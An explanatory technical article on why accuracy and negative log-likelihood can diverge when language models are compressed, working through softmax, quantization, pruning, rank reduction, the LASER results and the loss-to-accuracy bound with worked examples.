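# Why accuracy and negative log-likelihood can diverge in compressed language models

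## Accuracy, negative log-likelihood and compression

Compressing a language model means shrinking the stored numbers it computes with so that it needs less memory or time. Engineers usually check the result by measuring the model's accuracy on test questions or the probability it gives to the right text. These two measures can diverge. For example, a compressed model can answer more questions correctly than the original while giving the correct answers less probability.

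In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) reported several cases in which accuracy and negative log-likelihood diverged after they simplified one weight matrix at a time in three models. Both measures are calculated from the same list of probabilities, which the model produces.

### From logits to a chosen token

A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

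$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all four leaves them unchanged. The ratio between two probabilities is $e$ to the power of the gap, which for "all" and "the" is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35.

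Generating text requires a rule for choosing one token from this list. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "all", appends it to the text and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this produces generic, repetitive text, which is why most applications sample at random instead. But greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it suitable for tests. Sharma and colleagues use it for their benchmarks, and so does *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broad comparison of compression methods.

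### Scoring one question

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the $N$ questions of a test:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{correct answer}_i)$$

The unit is the nat. A correct answer with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.61. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss, log-loss or just loss, and it is what a model's initial training pushes down, one next token at a time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, over a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

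$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and offers (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter, (C) Venus and (D) Earth. After "Answer:", a model assigns probability 0.10 to A, 0.30 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.05 to D and 0.35 to the word "The", with the remaining 0.05 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The NLL of the correct answer is −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats. The perplexity on that token is $e^{1.20}$, or 3.33, which equals 1/0.30.

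The model is right under classification accuracy. Sharma and colleagues count a response as correct on this measure if the correct answer gets more probability than any other candidate, and B gets more than A, C or D. The 0.35 on "The" doesn't affect the result because "The" is not a candidate.

Generation accuracy is measured on the text the model writes. Sharma and colleagues generate a fixed number of tokens by greedy decoding (up to 10 or 15 for most of their open-ended question sets) and count the response as correct if the answer appears anywhere in it. In this example, greedy decoding starts with "The". If the model goes on to write that the largest planet is Jupiter, a scorer looking for "Jupiter" marks the response correct, even though a scorer that reads only the first token and expects the letter B would mark it wrong. The rule would also accept a sentence denying that the planet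 is Jupiter.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how to calculate classification accuracy from NLL step by step. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability of the correct choice over the whole vocabulary, which is 0.30 in the planet example. Dividing by the total probability of the four listed options, 0.60, gives the correct choice a share of 0.50. Accuracy is 1 if that share is the largest of the four and 0 otherwise. The calculation does not use the wrong options until the division, so the NLL of the correct answer alone is not enough to determine accuracy.

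When answers have several tokens, evaluators must choose whether to compare total NLLs or divide each total by the number of tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the NLLs add up, and longer answers tend to score worse just for being long. For example, an option of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total NLL of 2.08 nats, while a one-token option with probability 0.2 has a total of 1.61, so the short option is selected. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.69 and 1.61, so the long option is selected instead. Both conventions are in use, sometimes within one paper. *QuLoC* (2026), a study of low-rank compression, uses length-normalised scores for five of its six multiple-choice tasks and raw totals for the sixth.

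The amount of damage a paper finds depends heavily on how it measures accuracy. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested eight models on 16 short-answer tasks in four formats: choosing among candidates, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a JSON template (a structured data format) and writing it twice. They modelled the above-chance score in each format as decaying exponentially with damage. Under pruning and quantization, the typical decay exponent was 1.4 times as large for writing the bare answer as for choosing, 2.1 times for JSON and 6.5 times for writing the answer twice. At these rates, damage that halves the above-chance score for choosing leaves about 38% of the above-chance score for writing the bare answer and about 1% for writing it twice.

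Much of that last collapse is due to formatting. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format were outputs that broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the correct answer. Formatting doesn't explain all of the collapse, because when Wang and Bagci damaged the models at random and accepted any output that contained the answer, the exponent for writing was still 1.45 times the exponent for choosing.

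### Four ways to compress a model

Nearly all current models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. Each layer multiplies the hidden state by matrices of learned weights, among other steps, and adds the result back to the hidden state. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into logits. A change to the weights anywhere in the stack therefore changes the logits, some more than others.

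Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 in place of 16, by rounding it to the nearest point on a coarse grid. In its simplest form, with $b$ bits, the rule is

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

where $s$ is the step between grid points and the maximum runs over the group of numbers that share a grid. With 4 bits the divisor is 7. If the largest weight in the group is 1.4, the step is 0.2, so a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.08 becomes 0. A single outlier of 7.0 would stretch the step to 1.0 and wipe out every weight smaller than 0.5. The rounding errors feed into each sum that the layer computes, and so into the hidden state and the logits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, applied the same kind of rounding to activations, the intermediate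 values that pass between layers. They found that rounding small values to zero can hurt a model's recall of items in its prompt far more than random noise of the same size.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest version removes the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can still contribute a lot if its input is large. For example, a weight of 0.05 that multiplies an input of 40 contributes 2.0 to the sum, more than a weight of 0.9 that multiplies an input of 1. Wanda, a widely used method, therefore ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their inputs. Zeroing a weight removes its term from the sum, which changes the hidden state by the amount that term contributed. Von Rad and colleagues prune half of all weights, either freely or in a fixed pattern of two out of every four. The fixed pattern suits some hardware but harms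 the model more.

Layer removal takes out whole layers and joins up the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, trace most of the damage to the join, where a layer receives hidden states from a layer that was never its neighbour, without the contributions that the missing layers would have added. About 0.5% of the hidden state's coordinates vary far more across the gap than the others. Different methods also select different layers to remove. For Llama 2 7B, a method that selects layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input removes layers 23 to 29, while one that selects layers whose removal raises perplexity least removes 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24 and 27.

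Rank reduction replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one of the same shape. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix $W$ as a sum of elementary matrices, each of them one column $u_i$ times one row $v_i^\top$, with a weight $\sigma_i$, its singular value:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \sigma_3 \ge \dots$$

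Keeping the first $r$ terms gives the closest rank-$r$ approximation. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.1, dropping the last term loses 0.01 out of 10.01, or about 0.1% of the sum of the squared entries. The approximation takes less storage because it needs only $r$ columns and $r$ rows instead of the full matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and its rank-400 version needs about 3.3 million.

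A close copy of the matrix can still shift the logits substantially. Xu (2026) explains in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* that plain truncation minimises the error in the weights, but the error that matters in use is in the layer's output, which also depends on the inputs. If real inputs line up with a dropped term, the output error can be large even when $\sigma_i$ is small. For this reason, some newer methods rescale or refit the matrix on sample text.

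A small shift in the logits can change the NLL without changing the word that greedy decoding picks, while a larger shift can change both. In the four-word example, lowering the logit of "all" from 1.2 to 1.0 raises its NLL from 0.81 to 0.93 nats, but greedy decoding still picks "all" because its logit is still the highest. Lowering the logit below 0.9 makes greedy decoding pick a different word.

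### What "reasoning benchmark" covers

Papers in this literature use the word "reasoning" for very different tasks. Sharma and colleagues report gains on what they call reasoning benchmarks, and their eight datasets include one for guessing a person's gender from a short biography. Jurafsky and Martin describe MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions, as a test of both knowledge and reasoning. Others use the word only for problems that take several steps, which a model usually works through in writing (its "chain of thought") before it answers.

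| Benchmark | What it asks | Form of the answer | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Whether a claim based on Wikipedia is true | "true" or "false" | Classification accuracy |
| CounterFact | A single fact, such as an actress's mother tongue | A word or short phrase | Generation accuracy |
| BIG-bench epistemic reasoning | Whether one statement about people's beliefs follows from another | "entailment" or "non-entailment" | Classification accuracy |
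| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | One of four options | Classification accuracy |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems with several steps | Written working and a final number | Generation accuracy, on the final number |

A claim that compression preserves reasoning can hold for the top rows of this table but not for the bottom ones. Von Rad and colleagues classify MMLU as a test of knowledge and GSM8K as a test of reasoning. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 86% of its average score on the knowledge group, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Quantization to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method, left MMLU accuracy at 61.4% but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 30.2% to 19.8%. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) reports similar results for a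 low-rank method. With 40% of the original storage, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters kept 86–93% of their multiple-choice average but only 12–55% of their GSM8K accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter model kept 98.7% and 84.7%, respectively.

The benchmarks used to test knowledge and reasoning differ in format as well as content, so their scores alone don't show that compression spares knowledge and destroys reasoning. Wang and Bagci object that the task reported as fragile usually requires the model to write its answer, while the task reported as robust is usually multiple choice, where guessing alone earns 25–50%. For example, in von Rad and colleagues' results, GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, appears to withstand pruning better than GSM8K, which they attribute to its multiple-choice format. The pruned Llama model keeps 70% of its original GPQA-Diamond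 score, but its accuracy falls from 33.3% to 23.3%, which is no better than guessing.

### Why papers report accuracy, perplexity or both

Researchers judge compressed models mainly by accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual argument for a compression method: if the compressed model's benchmark accuracy is close to the original's, readers assume that little has been lost. Accuracy is easy to interpret, and it measures something users want from a model.

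Perplexity is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs only text, not questions and an answer key, which is why *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, describes it as a common quick check after compression. It also reflects small shifts in a model's probabilities that don't change any of its chosen answers. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, but this hardly matters here because a compressed model normally keeps the original's tokens.

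Many papers report both accuracy and perplexity, and the two need not agree. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports quantized versions of Vicuna 7B that beat the original's accuracy on two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, and finds no consistent trend in perplexity as the number of bits changes. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the two measures are usually computed on different texts. *QuLoC*, for example, measures perplexity on WikiText-2 and C4, which are collections of Wikipedia articles and web pages, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A disagreement could then come from the measures or from the texts. Sharma and colleagues removed that ambiguity by computing accuracy and log-loss on the same held-out questions.

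## A compressed model that answers better with a worse loss

In December 2023 Sharma and colleagues published layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which replaces a single weight matrix in a trained model with a low-rank approximation. They tested it on 24 model-benchmark pairs. In six of them, the edited model answered more questions correctly than the original but assigned less probability to the correct answers.

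The three models are older ones: RoBERTa (2019), GPT-J (2021) and Llama 2 7B (2023). RoBERTa also fills in blanked-out words instead of continuing a text. The results show that accuracy and loss can diverge on the same questions, but not how often this happens in current models.

### How LASER selects an edit

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block has four weight matrices, and the feed-forward block has two, an input matrix and an output matrix. A LASER edit specifies the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. For example, GPT-J's feed-forward input matrices have 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, so their rank is at most 4,096. Keeping a fraction of 0.01 leaves only the 40 components with the largest singular values.

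Sharma and colleagues first tried cuts throughout GPT-J, using the factual questions in CounterFact. Even large cuts to the attention blocks changed the loss on the answers very little. In the feed-forward blocks, cuts to early layers raised the loss, while cuts from about layer 20 onwards lowered it. For the other models and benchmarks, they searched only the feed-forward matrices.

For each pair, they set aside 20% of the questions for the search. They applied each candidate edit to the original model and selected the one with the highest accuracy on those questions. They then measured that edit's accuracy and loss on the other 80%. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster version of the method, counts nine possible fractions for each of the two matrices in every layer. That makes 216 candidates for RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, and 504 for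 GPT-J, which has 28. The same count gives 576 for Llama 2, which has 32.

The best edit differs between benchmarks. For GPT-J, it is in layer 24 on FEVER, layer 14 for guessing a person's gender from a short biography, and layer 18 for guessing their profession. The three gains come from different edited models, and the results don't include a single compressed GPT-J that achieves all of them.

LASER also saves little memory. A feed-forward input matrix in GPT-J holds about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model's 6 billion. According to the *LASER* project page, the released code doesn't yet store the reduced matrix in a smaller form. The method is more useful as evidence of how rank reduction affects a model's answers than as a way to shrink the model.

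### Six pairs in which accuracy and loss both rise

The table lists the six pairs in which Sharma and colleagues found both higher accuracy and higher loss. In all six, the selected edit reduced a feed-forward input matrix. A rise of $x$ nats in the average loss multiplies the typical probability of the correct answer (the geometric mean over questions) by $e^{-x}$, which gives the fifth column.

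| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Loss (nats) | Change in typical probability | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Bios Gender | 87.5% → 93.7% | 0.87 → 1.13 | −23% | 90% |
| RoBERTa | Bios Profession | 64.5% → 72.5% | 4.91 → 6.44 | −78% | 90% |
| GPT-J | FEVER | 50.2% → 56.2% | 1.24 → 1.27 | −3% | 1% |
| GPT-J | Bios Gender | 70.9% → 97.5% | 3.86 → 4.20 | −29% | 1% |
| GPT-J | Bios Profession | 75.6% → 82.1% | 4.64 → 4.91 | −24% | 1% |
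| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 50.5% → 56.2% | 0.95 → 1.04 | −9% | 5% |

Sharma and colleagues describe the loss as slightly worse in some cases. That description fits FEVER and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but not RoBERTa on professions, where the typical probability of the correct answer fell by more than three quarters. That edit removed only a tenth of the matrix's rank, so even a small reduction in rank can make the loss much worse.

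One of these six pairs has the largest accuracy gain of all 24. GPT-J's accuracy at guessing gender rose from 70.9% to 97.5%. Microsoft's talk *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER* presents this result as an example of the method's surprising gains. Over the same questions, the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. Both probabilities are very low for a task with only two possible answers. The edited model nearly always ranks the correct word above the wrong one, but it gives almost all its probability to other words.

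Both measures improved in 16 of the remaining 18 pairs. On CounterFact, for example, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% and its loss fell from 5.78 to 5.05. Accuracy hardly changed in the other two pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on TruthfulQA stayed at 56.2% while its loss fell from 1.60 to 1.42. On HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, GPT-J's accuracy went from 19.6% to 19.5% and its loss from 3.40 to 3.39. A tenth of a point is about 12 of the 11,700 HotPotQA questions.

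In all six divergent pairs, classification accuracy compares only the listed answers, while the loss is computed over the whole vocabulary. If an edit moves probability from both "male" and "female" to unrelated words, the loss rises, but the model's choice between the two can stay the same or improve.

The nine pairs that use generation accuracy show no such divergence. To produce a one-word answer by greedy decoding, a model has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary, so accuracy and loss depend on the same competitors. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) also points out that in many of the questions LASER corrects, the original model answered with a generic word such as "the". Removing that competitor helps both measures. If the six divergences were distributed at random among the 24 pairs, all six would be among the 15 classification pairs only about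 4% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the pairs share models and datasets.

Some of the accuracy gains may come from a shift towards one label. After the edit, Llama 2 scores 56.2% on TruthfulQA, exactly what RoBERTa scores both before and after its own edit. Sharma and colleagues use the benchmark to test whether models can label single statements as true or false, and unrelated models would get identical scores if each gave the same label to nearly every statement.

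The scores on epistemic reasoning, which also has two labels, fit the same explanation. RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at 37.1%. Sreeram and colleagues later found edits that raise GPT-J to 62.9%, which is 100% minus 37.1%. A model that switched from always giving one label to always giving the other would produce exactly that change. Counting how often each edited model gives each label would show whether this happened. If it did, the extra correct answers don't reflect better reasoning.

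### The effect of selecting edits by accuracy

Sharma and colleagues ranked several hundred candidate edits per model by accuracy, not by loss. This affects which divergences appear in their results. Suppose the original model has an accuracy of 55% and a loss of 1.10. One edit raises accuracy to 60% and the loss to 1.30, while another raises accuracy to 59% and lowers the loss to 1.00. Ranking by accuracy selects the first edit, so the published result is a divergence, whereas ranking by loss selects the second, which improves both measures.

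The six pairs show that the most accurate edit can have a worse loss than the original model. They don't show whether a slightly less accurate edit would have improved both measures. They also don't show how common the opposite divergence is, because a search for the most accurate edit is unlikely to select one that lowers both the loss and the accuracy.

Selection doesn't explain the six results, though. The researchers measured both accuracy and loss on questions not used in the search, and the accuracy gains are much larger than sampling error. On FEVER, for instance, accuracy rose by six percentage points, while the standard error with about 10,500 test questions is half a point. The losses have no error bars, so it is harder to tell whether FEVER's rise of 0.03 nats is more than noise.

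GPT-J's gains on CounterFact also look systematic. As Sharma and colleagues reduced the rank further, the model gave more correct answers without losing earlier ones, until the reduction became extreme. Removing the matrix entirely could also outperform the original model, but it did worse than reducing the rank. Setting the smallest weights in the late feed-forward layers to zero also raised accuracy, so the effect isn't specific to rank reduction.

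The best edit can depend heavily on which questions are used to search for it. Sreeram and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-J with 100 random questions instead of the first 20% of each dataset. Accuracy on epistemic reasoning rose from the 38.3% of the original LASER search to 62.6%, but accuracy on FEVER fell from 56.2% to 50.4%, almost back to the unedited model's 50.2%. They attribute the improvement on epistemic reasoning to a small and noisy dataset, whose first 20% can lead the search to a poor edit. They also argue that 100 questions are often enough because the edits mainly adapt the model to the format of the prompts and answers. If so, the gains are a poor measure of reasoning. They report only accuracy, not how the different edits affected the loss.

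The measure used for selection still matters for current models. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found that choosing layers by perplexity on Wikipedia text leads to different removals than choosing them by task accuracy. On Qwen3.8-27B, a search guided by task performance removed 16 of the 64 layers and kept 92% of the full model's accuracy.

Selecting by loss has drawbacks too. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) tests a search that ranks candidates by the NLL of the correct answer alone. The search improved both of the study's overall task scores in only one setting. In all four settings with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it worsened perplexity and increased the KL divergence, a measure of how much the compressed model's probabilities differ from the original's.

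### GPT-J's perplexity on its training corpus

Sharma and colleagues also tested LASER's effect on ordinary text by measuring GPT-J's perplexity on the validation split of the Pile, the collection of web pages, Wikipedia articles and other text used to train the model. Reducing feed-forward input matrices raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0, and reducing output matrices raised it to 4.9. NLL therefore rose by about 0.04 and 0.02 nats per token, respectively.

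On CounterFact, by contrast, the winning edit lowered GPT-J's loss on the correct answers by 0.73 nats. So rank reduction can improve the probabilities of benchmark answers while making the model slightly worse at predicting text in general. Seeing both effects requires both the CounterFact loss and the perplexity.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that adjusting the model's temperature might undo the rise in perplexity, though they "do not yet fully understand" what that rise corresponds to. Temperature sharpens or flattens all the probabilities without changing their order, so adjusting it would leave GPT-J's one-word answers on CounterFact as they are. It could help if the edit had made the model generally too confident or not confident enough, but it couldn't restore lost information about which word comes next.

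### Later studies that report both measures

*TensorLLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to the attention blocks of the same three models. It stacks a layer's attention matrices into a higher-dimensional array and approximates the array with fewer components. Accuracy rose in all 12 pairs of model and benchmark, and the loss also rose in four of them. The paper treats accuracy as the main measure and includes the loss for completeness.

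Two of the four divergences are on Bios Profession, which again uses classification accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.57% while its loss rose from 4.91 to 6.64. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.61% while its loss rose from 4.19 to 4.54. The other two are on HotPotQA, where the loss rose from 3.40 to 4.49 for GPT-J and from 3.15 to 9.80 for Llama 2.

The HotPotQA figures may partly reflect a difference in measurement. The accuracies of the original models match those in the LASER paper, which come from 80% of each dataset, while Gu and colleagues tested their own edits on the last 20%. They also edited each type of attention matrix in GPT-J separately. The HotPotQA loss was between 4.43 and 4.49 for all five kinds of edit, about one nat above the original's 3.40. Five different edits are unlikely to do nearly the same damage, so a change in the test questions or in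 how the loss was calculated is more plausible.

Comparing two sets of edited models avoids the borrowed baselines. Gu and colleagues applied LASER to the feed-forward blocks in both sets, but edited the attention blocks with LASER in the first and with their own method in the second. The second set had higher accuracy in all 12 pairs but also higher loss in six, including all three on FEVER. For RoBERTa on FEVER, its accuracy was 55.23% versus 53.6%, and its loss was 2.61 versus 1.18.

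Two of those six pairs are on HotPotQA, which uses generation accuracy, so the divergence isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. HotPotQA answers are often several tokens long and count as correct anywhere in the generated text. But the loss depends on how probable the answer is immediately after the prompt, so a model that writes a few other words first can get the question right and still have a high loss.

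Elichi and Jbilou (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*. They compared ordinary rank reduction with a version that treats the weight matrix as a three-dimensional array. They edited one late layer of GPT-J and tested it on 500 TruthfulQA statements. On the input matrix, the array version had higher accuracy (56.4% against 56.0%) but also a higher loss (1.008 against 0.977). On the output matrix, its accuracy advantage was the same and its loss was slightly lower. They suggest that the array version may sharpen the boundary between answers without improving the probabilities overall. But 0.4 points is two statements out of 500, and they describe the differences as trends that aren't statistically significant.

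Rank reduction in a larger model can produce the opposite mismatch. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) compares several methods for choosing how much rank to keep in each layer of Llama 3.1 70B. One of them, MRCS, had the third-best perplexity on Wikipedia text but lower average accuracy than a baseline that compressed every layer equally. Perplexity and accuracy were measured on different texts, so the mismatch doesn't show whether the model gave the correct benchmark answers more or less probability.

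## Choosing the right answer and giving it high probability

Accuracy depends only on which option gets the most probability, while NLL depends only on how much the correct option gets. This difference alone can make the two measures diverge. We can separate it from other causes by assuming that the listed options share all the probability. Their shares are called option-normalised probabilities.

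### A single question with several options

With $K$ options, the model ranks the correct one first only if its probability is above $1/K$, so the negative log-likelihood of a right answer is less than $\ln K$. When the model answers wrongly, some other option has at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct option then has a probability of at most one half, and its negative log-likelihood is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

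With four options, a right answer can cost anything up to 1.386 nats, and a wrong answer can cost anything from 0.693 upwards. Between those two values, the loss doesn't determine whether the answer is right:

| Correct option | Other three options | Answer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | Right | 1.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Right | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0 | Wrong | 0.92 |
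| 0.49 | 0.51, 0, 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

The wrong answer in the last row has about half the negative log-likelihood of the right answer in the first. The two middle rows follow an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, who point out that a model always answers correctly when it gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5, but a probability below 0.5 tells us little about accuracy.

Compression can therefore improve accuracy on a question while worsening negative log-likelihood. Suppose the original model gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 and the others 0.50, 0.03 and 0.02. The compressed model gives the correct option 0.35 and the others 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The model's answer changes from wrong to right, but the negative log-likelihood of the correct option rises from 0.80 to 1.05 nats.

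Accuracy also stays the same when probabilities shift but the top option doesn't change, as in the earlier example where "all" lost probability but remained the top choice. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe the same effect during training, when a model may be slowly learning an answer but its accuracy doesn't improve until that answer becomes more probable than the others. They compared ways of scoring 26 models of 2 billion parameters, looking for scores that rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer did better than accuracy for these small models, but accuracy became more competitive for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

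### Why two options are different

With two options, $\ln K$ equals $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. The loss is below this value exactly when the correct option has more than half the probability, which is also when the answer is right. If compression turns a wrong answer into a right one, the loss on that question has to fall.

The averages can still diverge, because accuracy counts every question as 0 or 1 while the loss has no upper limit. Suppose the original model gives the correct options on a two-question test probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30. It gets both questions wrong, and its average loss is 1.00 nats. The compressed model gives the correct options 0.55 and 0.05. It gets the first question right, so accuracy rises from 0% to 50%. The loss on that question falls by 0.20 nats, but the loss on the other rises by 1.79, which brings the average to 1.80.

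### The accuracy that a low loss guarantees

A low enough loss does guarantee some accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy. A fraction $1-a$ of the answers are wrong and cost at least $\ln 2$ each, while right answers cost at least 0. So

$$\text{NLL} \ge (1-a)\ln 2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \ge 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

*MaxMatch* (2022), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, proves the same bound from the logits. The loss on a question is $\ln \sum_i e^{z_i - z_c}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $z_c$ is the logit of the correct option. The correct option contributes 1 to the sum. If another option has a higher logit, it contributes more than 1, so the sum exceeds 2 and the loss exceeds $\ln 2$.

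It is easy to put $\ln K$ in place of $\ln 2$ by mistake. *BARACK* (2022), a paper on making classifiers reliable across subgroups, makes this mistake, on the grounds that a wrong answer means the correct class has a probability of at most $1/K$. That is true only for two classes. A model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.49 and one wrong option 0.51 has an accuracy of 0% and a loss of 0.713. With four options, the mistaken formula would give an accuracy of at least 48.5%.

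Even the correct formula guarantees little accuracy at the losses found in practice. The guaranteed minimum is 85.6% at a loss of 0.1 and 27.9% at a loss of 0.5, and it is zero from $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) upwards. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and loss for Qwen3 models on six benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task). Ten of the 12 losses were above $\ln 2$. The table compares the guaranteed minimum with the actual accuracy for the other two losses and one of the ten.

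| Benchmark | Stage | Loss | Guaranteed accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Before fine-tuning | 0.947 | None | 91.2% |
| Circuit Logic (output of a logic circuit) | After fine-tuning | 0.294 | 57.6% | 84.2% |
| SRQA (matching an equation to a plot) | After fine-tuning | 0.092 | 86.7% | 96.6% |

Of the 48 losses that Sharma and colleagues report for LASER and the original models, 47 are too high to guarantee anything.

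There is no similar formula for inferring low accuracy from a high loss. If a model gives the correct option a probability of one in a million and answers wrongly, its loss on that question is 13.8 nats. In a set of 100 questions, that answer adds 0.138 nats to the average loss but lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof works only if the same numbers determine both the ranking and the loss, and those numbers add up to no more than 1. Length-normalised scores can break both conditions. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice tests, EleutherAI's standard evaluation software generally reports two accuracies for these tests. "acc" ranks options by their raw log-probability, while "acc_norm" first divides each log-probability by the number of characters in the option.

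*OLMES* objects that dividing an answer's negative log-likelihood by its length in characters can change the choice between "yes" and "no" merely because "no" is shorter. Suppose "no" is correct and has a probability of 0.55, against 0.45 for "yes". Their negative log-likelihoods are 0.60 and 0.80 nats, so "no" is chosen. Per character, they are 0.30 and 0.27, so "yes" is chosen. The answer then counts as wrong even though the correct option's negative log-likelihood is 0.60 nats, below the supposed minimum of 0.693 for a wrong answer.

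Calculating the loss from the per-character scores doesn't help, because they aren't probabilities. Converting them back to "probabilities" gives 0.74 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", which add up to 1.51. Another correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability without the question. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this as measuring how much the question raises the option's likelihood. An option whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20 gets a value of 20, which makes its "loss" negative. Qian and colleagues note that only the raw scores give true model probabilities. Dividing the adjusted values by their total restores the guarantee, but only for a loss calculated from the resulting shares.

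Raw scores can also select the wrong answer when one option is the beginning of another. A model might give "New York" a probability of 0.90 and "New York City" 0.80, since the first probability includes every text that starts with "New York". If "New York City" is correct, the model is marked wrong even though the correct answer's negative log-likelihood is only 0.22 nats.

### Higher accuracy with a worse loss

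Take a test with two options per question and call the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence. The original model is right on 70% of questions and always has a confidence of 0.70. The compressed model is right on 80% and always has a confidence of 0.95. Over 100 questions, their losses are as follows:

| | Original model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each right answer | 0.357 | 0.051 |
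| Cost of each wrong answer | 1.204 | 2.996 |
| Total for right answers | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Total for wrong answers | 36.1 | 59.9 |
| **Average loss (NLL)** | **0.611** | **0.640** |

The compressed model makes a third fewer mistakes, but each one adds two and a half times as much to the loss. Its right answers add almost nothing, but right answers added little before compression too, so the reduction is too small to compensate. With a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the same 80% accuracy would have given a loss of 0.500.

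This happens because the logarithm is much steeper near 0 than near 1. Raising the correct option's probability from 0.70 to 0.95 reduces negative log-likelihood by 0.31 nats, but an equal drop from 0.30 to 0.05 increases it by 1.79 nats.

*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar change with a model whose probabilities for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05 after quantization. The chosen answer stays the same, so accuracy does too. The loss falls by 0.62 nats if that answer is right and rises by 2.28 nats if it is wrong. If a model changed this way on every question, its average loss would improve only if it answered more than 78.6% of them correctly.

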